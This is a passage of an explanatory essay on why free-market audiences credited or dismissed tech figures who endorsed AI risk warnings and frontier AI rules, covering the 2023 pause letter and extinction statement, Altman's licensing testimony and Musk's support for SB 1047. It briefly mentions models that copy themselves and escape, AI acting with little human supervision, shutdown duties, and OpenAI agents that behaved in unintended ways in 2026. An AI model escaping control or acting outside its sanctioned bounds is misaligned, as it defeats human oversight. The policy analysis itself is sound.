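# Tech-libertarians who endorsed AI catastrophe warnings or frontier AI rules, and how free-market audiences responded

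## Why an unexpected endorsement might persuade, and why it might not

Since 2023, several well-known people in technology who usually distrust government regulation have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or have backed laws aimed at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. They include the Silicon Valley figures who signed two public statements in 2023, Elon Musk, the policy writer Dean Ball, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain. Some libertarians in the rationalist community, an online movement that has discussed the dangers of AI since the 2000s, have done the same.

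Campaigners for AI rules have reason to want unexpected allies, because a listener who dismisses a politician's warning might take the same warning seriously from someone who shares his dislike of politicians. But he might also suspect a trick. In August 2024, Musk, who was running an AI company, wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models (the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it). A reader who distrusts regulators could reason that the danger must be real if a man with an AI company to lose supports the bill, or that Musk expected it to hurt his competitors more than it hurt him.

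### The audience and the messengers

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or damage, either through misuse (someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, say) or because people lose control of it. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many people worry about AI-assisted weapons but find extinction far-fetched, so endorsing one claim should not count as endorsing the other. Frontier AI rules are legal duties that apply only to the developers of the most capable models.

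The free-market audience includes libertarian writers and think tanks, venture investors, and voters who favour small government, all of whom start out distrusting regulation. A prominent investor among them is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose "libertarian-ish aversion to regulation" Axios described in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). A think-tank economist distrusts regulation because of a theory about how it goes wrong, while an investor has money in the companies that a new law would burden. One endorsement could therefore easily persuade some of these people and not others.

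A tech-libertarian is someone in or around the technology world who generally favours free markets and distrusts regulation. The label fits some of these people loosely, Musk most of all, and the best check on it is how each man describes his own politics. A counter-stereotypical messenger is a speaker who takes a position his audience would not expect from someone like him, so whether a speaker qualifies depends on who is listening. A programmer who has spent ten years on rationalist forums may surprise a small-government voter by asking for an AI law without surprising anyone who knows the forums.

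### How a surprising view persuades

Social psychologists explain the persuasive effect of an unexpected endorsement by how listeners account for a speaker's view. If the speaker's background or audience would explain the view, listeners have no need to suppose that the facts explain it too. If neither would, the facts become the most likely explanation.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this idea in an experiment published in 1978. Wood described and extended it in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), a master's thesis supervised by Eagly. Subjects read about a small western town whose main employer had to decide how to handle its waste. The company could make major changes and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk permanently polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the environmental side.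 The experimenters varied his past (ties to industry or to environmental interests) and his audience (company workers, or environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism). He was more persuasive when the speech went against his past ties or what his audience wanted to hear.

The experiment separated two suspicions about a speaker. Subjects thought the lawyer with an environmental past was sincere, but that his past had biased his view of the facts. The researchers called this a knowledge bias. When he told a crowd what it already believed, subjects thought he was insincere, which is a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive. So a listener can believe that a worried technologist is sincere and still learn little from him.

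The psychologist Harold Kelley had already named both halves of this reasoning. Applied to endorsements, discounting means that a listener gives the speaker's view less weight because a private motive would explain it. Augmentation means that the listener gives it more weight because the speaker's known leanings should have pushed him the other way.

The subjects in the river experiment began neutral, unlike a free-market audience. Wood later tested people who already disagreed with the message. She had 288 female students read interviews with a fictional student, Jim H., who argued against the reader's own view on restricting pornography on campus. Some readers knew that Jim was a strong defender or a strong critic of free speech, while a control group knew nothing about his leanings. When he argued against the position his views on free speech suggested, readers judged him less biased and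 more objective, and they attributed his position more to factual evidence. They also rated him less consistent, a small sign that a convert's credibility comes with a drawback.

The effect on their opinions was much weaker and only marginally significant. Neither the surprising Jim nor the predictable one differed detectably from the control. (Wood writes in one sentence of her results that the predictable Jim was more persuasive, but in her discussion that the surprising one was.) The thesis is good evidence that listeners reason about a speaker's motives, but poor evidence that this reasoning changes their opinions much.

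Political scientists and economists reach a similar conclusion by assuming a listener who wants to make the best decision and knows that his advisers are imperfect. Randall Calvert, in a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, showed that under reasonable conditions such a listener should prefer sources that lean his way, a practice called selective exposure. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains how this can help. When a biased adviser recommends something unexpected, he alerts the decision maker to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. A libertarian who reads mostly libertarians may therefore have a fairly good way of learning about dangers, provided he heeds their unexpected warnings.

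The political version has a proverb, "only Nixon could go to China", after the fiercely anti-communist American president who opened relations with Mao's government. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) models this by separating policy questions that everyone could agree on if they knew the facts from questions of values, where no facts would bring agreement. Politicians know which kind they face and voters do not, so only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is a good idea. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) also assumes that politicians know more than voters, and finds conditions under which a governing party improves its electoral prospects by proposing something more out of character.

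How much an endorsement sways a libertarian depends heavily on whether his objection to frontier AI rules rests on information or values. If he expects the rules to do more harm than good, new evidence about the danger could change his mind, and so could a trusted colleague who has seen that evidence. The colleague's opinion of the danger would matter little if he opposes the rules because he thinks the state has no right to license software.

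Even in politics, the pattern has exceptions. Tyler Cowen conceded in the Marginal Revolution post *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (2013) that the effect "does not always operate", and noted that Mao was not the one who deregulated the Chinese economy. The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* disputes the case behind the proverb, granting that the logic seems persuasive but rejecting the claim.

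Newspaper endorsements give a test with real voters. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, combined daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns, about 32,000 respondents in all, with the dates on which newspapers endorsed a candidate. In their model a newspaper receives a noisy signal of which candidate is better, and endorses the Democrat if the signal clears a threshold $p$. The further right the paper leans, the higher its $p$. Readers know roughly where their paper stands, so a Democratic endorsement shifts their view of the candidates in proportion to

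$$\frac{\phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)}$$

and a Republican one in proportion to $\phi(p)/\Phi(p)$, where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The denominator in each case is simply the probability that the paper would make that endorsement. The less likely it was, the more it counts. Knight and Chiang estimated that the *New York Times* had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000. On their formula, a *Times* endorsement of George W. Bush would have shifted readers' judgement nine times as far as its endorsement of Al Gore did (0.9 divided by 0.1).

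Knight and Chiang estimated modest effects. The *Times* endorsement of Gore and the *Dallas Morning News* endorsement of Bush, both predictable, each won over less than 1% of the paper's readers. Surprising endorsements from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* won over about 3%. When they ignored credibility and treated all endorsements alike, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The credibility result survived most of their checks, but it weakened when they allowed each paper's readers to follow their own trend, and it lost statistical significance when they inferred a paper's leanings from all the residents of its market instead of its readers. These small effects are a reason for caution about predictions that one famous convert will win over a whole political camp.

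### The same reasoning in numbers

A listener might give a proposed AI rule a 30% chance of being worthwhile, then hear someone endorse it. How much the endorsement should change his estimate depends on how often that speaker endorses good rules compared with bad ones. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for the people discussed here.

| Who endorses the rule | Chance he endorses a good rule | Chance he endorses a bad rule | Ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
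|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habitual regulator | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | about 34% |
| A known sceptic of regulation | 30% | 3% | 10 | about 81% |
| The same sceptic, with a 40% chance that he is serving himself | 42% | 26% | 1.6 | about 41% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Good rules that the sceptic endorses make up 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of all the possibilities, and bad rules that he endorses make up 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.021. Given his endorsement, the chance that the rule is good is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.021), or 81%. The habitual regulator approves of most rules, good or bad, so his approval raises the listener's estimate by only four points.

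If the habitual regulator declines to endorse, the listener's belief drops from 30% to about 10%, but it drops only to about 24% if the sceptic declines. Each speaker is most informative when he goes against his habits, as Calvert and Myers each argued about biased advisers.

The bottom row assumes that a self-serving speaker endorses the rule 60% of the time whether it is good or bad, because he cares about his own advantage. The listener's belief that the rule is good falls from 81% to 41%. Even a 10% suspicion that the speaker is self-serving lowers it to about 62%. Honest endorsements from a sceptic are rare, which makes one persuasive but also makes a self-serving motive a likelier explanation for it. A listener who began with a 40% suspicion should raise it to about 78% after hearing the endorsement.

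This is why an argument about a tech-libertarian's endorsement so easily turns into one about the person who made it. The numbers for the rule itself are the same in the second and third rows.

### Three ways of refusing the signal

A listener who does not want to change their mind, or has good reason not to, can attribute the endorsement to a hidden interest. Free-market audiences already have a theory for this. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, recalled reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. Some even feared that economists would get rid of the rules. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays: Baptists, who have moral reasons, and bootleggers, who benefit when their legal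 competition shuts down. The phrase now describes any coalition in which sincere moral advocates and people who profit from a rule both push for it.

Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" idea is closely related to regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped by, and serves, the firms it is meant to restrain. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) presents the idea as a footnote to the economic theory of regulation associated with George Stigler, which predicts which interest groups will win the contest to capture a regulator. Yandle added that lasting social regulation needs both money and moral argument.

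He also described a case similar to a tech-libertarian's conversion. In June 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases, and Friends of the Earth took credit. Yandle also cited a remark by the chairman of Shell's transport and trading company that Shell was promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, such as India and China. Limits on carbon hurt coal most and should win customers for gas. Yandle's readers could therefore explain Shell's exit by its interest in selling gas, while an environmentalist could explain it by public pressure.

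Free-market audiences still use the theory. The libertarian magazine Reason interviewed Yandle in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, and the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek called the 1983 article "seminal" in *Quotation of the Day* (2025). Andreessen (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which has a section titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his description of the Baptists as "naive ideologues" and the Bootleggers as "cynical operators". The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quoted his warning against letting big AI companies achieve regulatory capture through "incorrect claims of AI risk". The following month, according to Fortune (2023), he repeated the comparison with Prohibition on a podcast that his firm sponsors.

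Unlike Yandle's theory, Andreessen's version has no place for a speaker who is informed, sincere and right. It treats anyone who warns about AI as a fool or a profiteer, so no endorsement could ever count as evidence, even one that goes against the endorser's interests. Yandle's theory is easier to test because it identifies the details of a rule that bootleggers care about, such as stricter terms for newcomers than for existing firms, exemptions for those already in the market, or a required technology that somebody already owns. Suspicion of an endorser is strong if a frontier AI rule has such features and he would benefit from them, and weak if the rule's costs fall mainly on his own company. Finding a bootlegger does not refute the Baptist, who may be right about drink. Opponents have interests too, since an investor in AI companies has as plain a motive for opposing a rule as any incumbent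 has for supporting one.

A listener can dismiss the endorsement more quickly by saying the speaker "was never one of us", which requires no knowledge of his finances. This moves the speaker from the table's second row to its first, where an endorsement is worth four points instead of fifty-one. Sometimes the move is fair, because a man who has asked for AI oversight for years is no sceptic on this subject, whatever he thinks about taxes. It looks much less fair when the audience claimed him as one of its own until he disagreed. What the audience said about him beforehand is therefore better evidence of whether he belonged than what it says afterwards.

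Shared ideology can also weaken an endorsement. The listener accepts that the speaker is honest and has no money at stake, but notes that everyone in the speaker's circle believes this anyway. This is the knowledge bias of the river experiment. If members of the circle would endorse 90% of good AI rules and 70% of bad ones, an endorsement lifts the listener from 30% to only about 36%, however libertarian they are on everything else. Shared ideology matters even more when a group endorses. Two independent sceptics, each with the rates in the table, would take the listener to about 98%. If the second merely follows the first, the listener should stay at 81%, and a hundred signatures from one social circle may be little more evidence than a few.

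This objection is the most respectable of the three, I think most economists would agree, but it can prove too much. 

That ranking is a judgement and isn't based on any survey of economists. People in a circle may share a belief because they looked at the same facts and drew the right conclusion. Doctors mostly agree that smoking is harmful, for example, and their agreement is no reason to discount them. It helps to know how a member came to the belief and whether he held the opposite view first.

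### Four questions for each case

The weight of an endorsement, and what became of it, comes down to four questions.

1. What did he endorse? Signing a sentence about extinction is cheap and commits nobody to a law. Backing a particular bill means accepting its details, and the details are where Yandle expects the bootleggers to be. Some speakers have done one and refused the other.
2. What did it cost him? The cost could be legal duties for his own company, or the loss of friends, funders or standing among people he agrees with on most things. A speaker who stood to gain belongs nearer the bottom row of the table.
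3. Did the audience count him as its own? Here the evidence has to date from before the endorsement, for the reason given above, and the speaker's own description of his politics belongs with it.
4. What does the record show of the response? Published replies come mostly from people who argue in public for a living, and they are the least likely to announce that a rival's ally has changed their minds. An investor or voter who quietly moved a few points leaves no trace in them. Field experiments on messengers can pick up shifts of that size, though seldom for the particular men and bills at issue.

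## The Silicon Valley signers of the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Silicon Valley founders and investors signed both, and free-market critics soon suspected the most prominent signers of wanting protection from competitors.

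### What the two texts asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) demanded far more than the extinction statement. It called on all labs to publicly and verifiably pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also asked for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Anyone who signed out of fear of losing control of AI was therefore also asking for a considerably larger role for government.

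A signature also doesn't show which danger the signer had in mind, because the letter lists propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation in the same paragraph. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague too. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, and stressed that the pause would bind only a very small pool of companies.

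The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier to voice such worries, and to show experts who held them privately how many others shared them. A signer could favour a world treaty, a voluntary code or no law at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it, although he had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) pointed out that the one-sentence statement hardly contains more nuance.

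Neither organisation had a strong check on who signed. The pause letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and people added false names to it. The Future of Life Institute then tightened its process and vouched for the names at the top of the list, but not for the tens of thousands below them (the total was 31,810 in August 2026). It also said that more than 1,800 chief executives had signed within days, though anyone who has registered a company can use that title. Only the institute's staff and a few outside experts had worked on the text, and the other signers first saw it when they were asked to sign. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes confirming signatures by email or personal contact. This is good enough for famous people, who would have complained if they had been listed falsely.

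### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

Fortune (2023) named these founders among the signers of the pause letter: Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generator company Stability AI, Connor Leahy of the AI lab Conjecture, Evan Sharp of Pinterest and Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprinted the top of the list, which also includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Craig Peters, the head of Getty Images.

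The heads of the leading labs, who had not signed the pause letter, signed the extinction statement. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, as The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported. Musk and Wozniak did not sign either. Mostaque, Leahy and Tallinn signed both texts.

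The table sorts the main technology signers by their interests. The last two columns are judgements from their businesses and public roles.

| Signers | Text | What they might gain or lose | Why a free-market reader might claim them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Hassabis, Amodei (leading AI labs) | Statement | A licence could keep rivals out, but would also burden their own labs | They built companies, and little else |
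| Mostaque, Leahy (smaller AI firms) | Both | A pause would hold back bigger rivals, while a licence might shut them out | Little reason |
| Musk | Letter | A pause would give a latecomer time to catch up | The strongest reason on the letter, though a loose fit |
| Wozniak, Sharp (consumer technology) | Letter | Little direct stake | Little reason |
| Tallinn; Dustin Moskovitz of Asana | Both; statement | Investments in Anthropic | Little reason |
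| Larsen; Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum | Letter; statement | No obvious stake in AI rules | Cryptocurrency has many libertarians |
| Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital, Ela Madej of 50Y (venture investors) | Statement | Depends on which companies their funds own | They make their living from lightly regulated start-ups |

Peters is similar to Wozniak, except that his company sells pictures, which image generators threaten to replace. Tallinn is harder to place because he had invested in Anthropic but had also helped found both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the institute that wrote the letter. His role in founding these organisations suggests that he probably does worry about the danger, and it also means his signature would not have surprised anyone who knew of him.

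The lists give signers' job titles but not their politics, so they don't show how many were libertarians. The titles also give free-market readers little reason to see the signers as allies. Among the hundreds of names that the Center for AI Safety displays first, nobody lists a post at a libertarian think tank or magazine, and the closest is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative foreign-policy think tank. The politicians include a Democratic congressman, Ted Lieu, and Baburam Bhattarai, who was prime minister of Nepal for its Maoist party. On the pause letter, Andrew Yang, who had run for president on a promise of a universal basic income, appears a few lines below Musk. At most five of the well-known signers have a claim to the tech-libertarian label. Buterin is the clearest case of a signer from a world that distrusts the state, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the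 rationalist community, also signed the statement.

Many signatures also came from the same few organizations. More than two dozen of the listed signers worked at OpenAI, and five worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a large funder of AI safety work. Together they represent only a few independent opinions, and a libertarian who distrusted this circle would have found no outsider among them whose judgement he already trusted.

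The two texts were weak evidence of sincerity for opposite reasons. The pause letter called for a sacrifice, but mainly from companies whose leaders didn't sign it, OpenAI first among them. Musk, who did sign, had his own chatbot, Grok, competing with ChatGPT before the end of the year. The extinction statement was signed by the people with most to lose from regulation, but it required nothing of them. In neither text did a company head back a definite rule that would bind his own company, which is what ought to impress a sceptic.

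### Altman asks for a licence

Altman came closest to offering that, two weeks before he signed the statement. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He proposed requiring companies to get a licence and test their models before releasing them, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. An American or global agency would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, 2023, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*). He also wanted the agency to block models that could copy themselves and escape, SecurityWeek reported.

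He told the senators that only a small number of companies could train such models, and that oversight should focus on those companies, including his own. GeekWire (2023) called this a marked contrast with the technology leaders of the past. The senators received his testimony well. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Peter Welch, Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among those who supported a federal AI agency.

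Free-market readers had reason to interpret the same testimony differently. Economists have long studied occupational and business licences as barriers to entry, and the market leader was asking for licensing. Senators and witnesses mentioned the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for regulation, and Altman called the nuclear commission "a great analogy". Libertarians often blame that commission for how few reactors America builds, and Altman's comparison would have given those who did a good reason to oppose him.

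Two weeks later his name appeared near the top of the extinction statement. The statement does not propose an agency, but readers who remembered the hearing knew that one of its most famous signers wanted one. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline that day whether the warning was a marketing ploy, so free-market readers were not alone in their suspicion.

### Andreessen and *Reason* reply

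Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June, a week after the statement. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that Andreessen told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, a podcast for Andreessen's firm, Andreessen and Casado (2023) went on to discuss why the free market should decide AI's future.

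In the essay he challenged the sincere believers in the danger, whom he called Baptists, to say what their testable hypothesis was, what observation would refute it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Finding no answers, he said he would also question their motives, something he normally avoided. The demand for a testable claim is fair, and people warning of extinction in 2023 had trouble meeting it, but his charge about motives could not meet it either.

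He described the bootleggers more concretely. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast in July, according to Fortune. He argued that regulation would keep anyone without fleets of lawyers and policy staff out of the AI business. This explains Altman's licensing proposal quite well, but not the pause letter, which the market leader had refused to sign. It also hardly applies to Wozniak or Buterin, who ran no AI company for a cartel to protect.

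Andreessen had a stake too, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), backs AI start-ups and would lose if licences kept them out. Thompson, who generally agreed with him about AI, raised the point in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that venture capitalists tend to argue for whatever helps their investments. a16z later extended the bootlegger charge to advocacy groups, accusing them of taking money from philanthropic networks and from established corporations that gain when competition slows.

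*Reason* reached a similar conclusion about regulation through different reasoning. Its editor in chief, Mangu-Ward (2024), opened *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* by admitting that she had no idea whether AI would shorten the working week or destroy the world, and that nobody else knew either. She did warn of regulatory capture, because a handful of companies with billions invested and a huge head start would benefit from regulations written with their input. She quoted Altman calling that worry a "transparently, intellectually dishonest response", as well as his remark that such a powerful technology should not depend on trusting one company or one person. She replied that politicians deserved no more trust than he did.

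Her argument would hold even if Altman were completely sincere. If the best-informed people in the field disagree about what to do, she asked, why would Congress work it out before them? She granted that AI leaders spend much of their time asking whether they should build the technology at all, and called that a good question. But she doubted the government's competence, and a chief executive's signature has no bearing on that. To persuade her, an endorser would have had to explain why this agency would do better than others, which the extinction statement left out by design.

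### What the warnings did to opinion

The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but that poll came before the extinction statement, so it can't show whether the signers changed public opinion. No poll appears to have compared opinion just before and just after either text, or to have asked free-market respondents specifically what they thought of the signers.

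The response is easier to see among institutions. Within days of the pause letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The Future of Life Institute counted both responses as momentum, though they came from organisations that already favoured regulation. By September 2023, state legislators had introduced 191 bills related to AI, 440% more than the year before, according to figures from the software industry group BSA that Mangu-Ward cited. She attributed the increase to ChatGPT itself, which is probably right for most of it, but no study isolates the signatures' effect.

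Some Republicans moved towards regulation. Graham supported an agency, and Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing a framework with licences and a new regulator. Neither Graham nor Hawley is a libertarian, though, and Hawley had criticised big technology companies for years. The published free-market reaction was opposition, and Andreessen said that Washington's alarm provoked him to write. The warnings may have affected free-market readers in private, but the best-known free-market spokesmen treated them as a threat to organise against.

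### Testing the charge of self-interest

A chief executive who asks for licensing may believe the technology is dangerous, may want to keep competitors out, or may see that asking makes him look responsible while no bill is close enough to affect him. His testimony would sound much the same in all three cases, so judging his motive requires other evidence.

Altman's licence would have applied only to the most capable systems, so a small company would not have needed one until it approached the frontier. That answers Andreessen's complaint about fleets of lawyers for most start-ups, but it also means the rule would first apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor. Altman asked for no exemption and volunteered OpenAI for oversight, which counts in his favour, though a company that already has lawyers, money and senators' attention can comply with a licence more easily than one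 that doesn't. The design is therefore consistent with both a sincere safety proposal and an attempt to protect OpenAI from competition.

A company's response to an actual bill is better evidence of its motives than its general statements, because a bill forces it to choose. A company that wanted a cartel should back a bill that burdens its rivals more. A sincere one should accept a reasonable bill even when it gains no advantage, or at least propose a workable alternative. A company that only liked the sound of regulation would probably object once it saw the text. Fifteen months after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

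Altman moved further from his licensing proposal in May 2025, when he told senators that winning the AI race would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this as far removed from his testimony two years before. The change fits poorly with Andreessen's cartel theory, because OpenAI was still a market leader and would still have benefited from a barrier to entry. It fits no better with the view that Altman had asked for restraint because he was worried. The explanation that best fits both hearings is that he asked for regulation when senators wanted to hear about safety, and for speed when they wanted to hear about competition with China.

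Other explanations are possible. Altman could sincerely have favoured licensing in 2023 and decided by 2025 that American rules would hand the lead to Chinese companies, or that an agency would do the job badly. Free-market critics had been telling him much the same all along. Changing his mind about licences also doesn't mean he changed it about the danger, which is all the statement he signed mentions. A reader who had discounted Altman in 2023 could feel vindicated about his politics, but his reversal isn't evidence about the risk of extinction.

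Better evidence of sincerity would be a company accepting a disadvantage before any law required it and before its rivals did the same. By September 2026 there was some evidence of this kind. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable model for just over two weeks after its agents behaved in unintended ways. When Dario Amodei called that month for the leading companies to slow down, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all supported him, according to The Indian Express. Musk had last agreed to a pause in 2023. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation.

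Amodei also asked for antitrust waivers so that the companies could coordinate. This was easy to criticize, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce are a cartel in the ordinary legal sense, whatever their reasons. The investor David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and argued that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

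## Elon Musk's endorsement of California's SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047 would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let California's attorney general sue those who failed to. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. By August it had divided the AI companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement the year before. On 26 August, two days before the state Assembly voted, Elon Musk posted on X that California should probably pass it. He had endorsed Donald Trump for president six weeks earlier, and the bill would have applied to his own AI company, xAI.

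### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar ones, which would rise only with inflation. Covering a start-up that spent $5 million on a model would therefore have required a new law.

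The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. A legislator could support preventing these harms without believing that AI might end humanity.

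SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for shutting the model down, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also required annual outside audits from 2026, gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, and barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers.

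The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, although Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would wreck open-source AI, in which anyone can download and modify a model. The developer still owed reasonable care over copies and some modified versions in other people's hands, so Meta, which gives its Llama models away, had more to worry about than a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

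The attorney general could seek damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, he could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

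SB 1047 was stricter before an Assembly committee passed it with significant amendments on 15 August. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic had asked for much narrower enforcement before any harm had happened, and for the removal of the proposed Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause, and the requirement that cloud companies check who was renting their computers. The amendments removed the perjury clause and replaced the proposed division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, but kept the customer checks. Quartz reported that Wiener had dropped the oversight body, but the final text includes the board. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but as a direct but partial precaution against regulatory capture, no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

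### Who stood where

Free-market critics had settled on regulatory capture as their objection well before Musk endorsed the bill. In July, Fortune (2024) described a worry that AI regulation would benefit a few developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator went further and presented the bill as a ploy by market leaders to protect themselves from competition. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* countered that no big technology company had publicly supported it.

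The table sets out the main positions by late August. The last column is a judgement about what a suspicious reader could point to.

| Who | Position | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Against | Invest in AI start-ups |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Against, or critical | Would have to comply |
| Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren (members of Congress), London Breed (mayor of San Francisco) | Against | Represent an area that lives from technology |
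| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Runs an AI start-up |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (AI researchers) | For | No AI company to protect |
| Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsors | Advocacy is their work |
| Anthropic | "Benefits likely outweigh its costs" | Would have to comply, and had shaped the amendments |
| Musk | "Probably" for | Owned xAI |

Yann LeCun of Meta and Dean Ball also opposed the bill. The rationalist writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander supported it. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, gave the standard Silicon Valley objection the day before Musk's post: "We're simply too early in the state of AI to taper progress."

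OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill in the week before Musk's post. That should have embarrassed anyone who thought the bill was written for OpenAI's benefit. Alexander enjoyed this in his account of the fight on Astral Codex Ten, but he did not think it had changed any opponent's mind or even stopped any of them from calling the bill a big-company plot. He was not a neutral observer, but if OpenAI's lobbying against the bill did not persuade these opponents, Musk's post was unlikely to.

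### The post, and ten years of earlier ones

Musk's two-sentence statement said "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," but that "all things considered" California "should probably pass" the bill. His only argument was that AI should be regulated like any other product or technology that could endanger the public, a position he said he had advocated for over 20 years. He didn't discuss any of the bill's provisions or mention extinction. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* carried both sentences to a business audience that leans right, so his reasoning reached people who would not have read Hinton on the subject.

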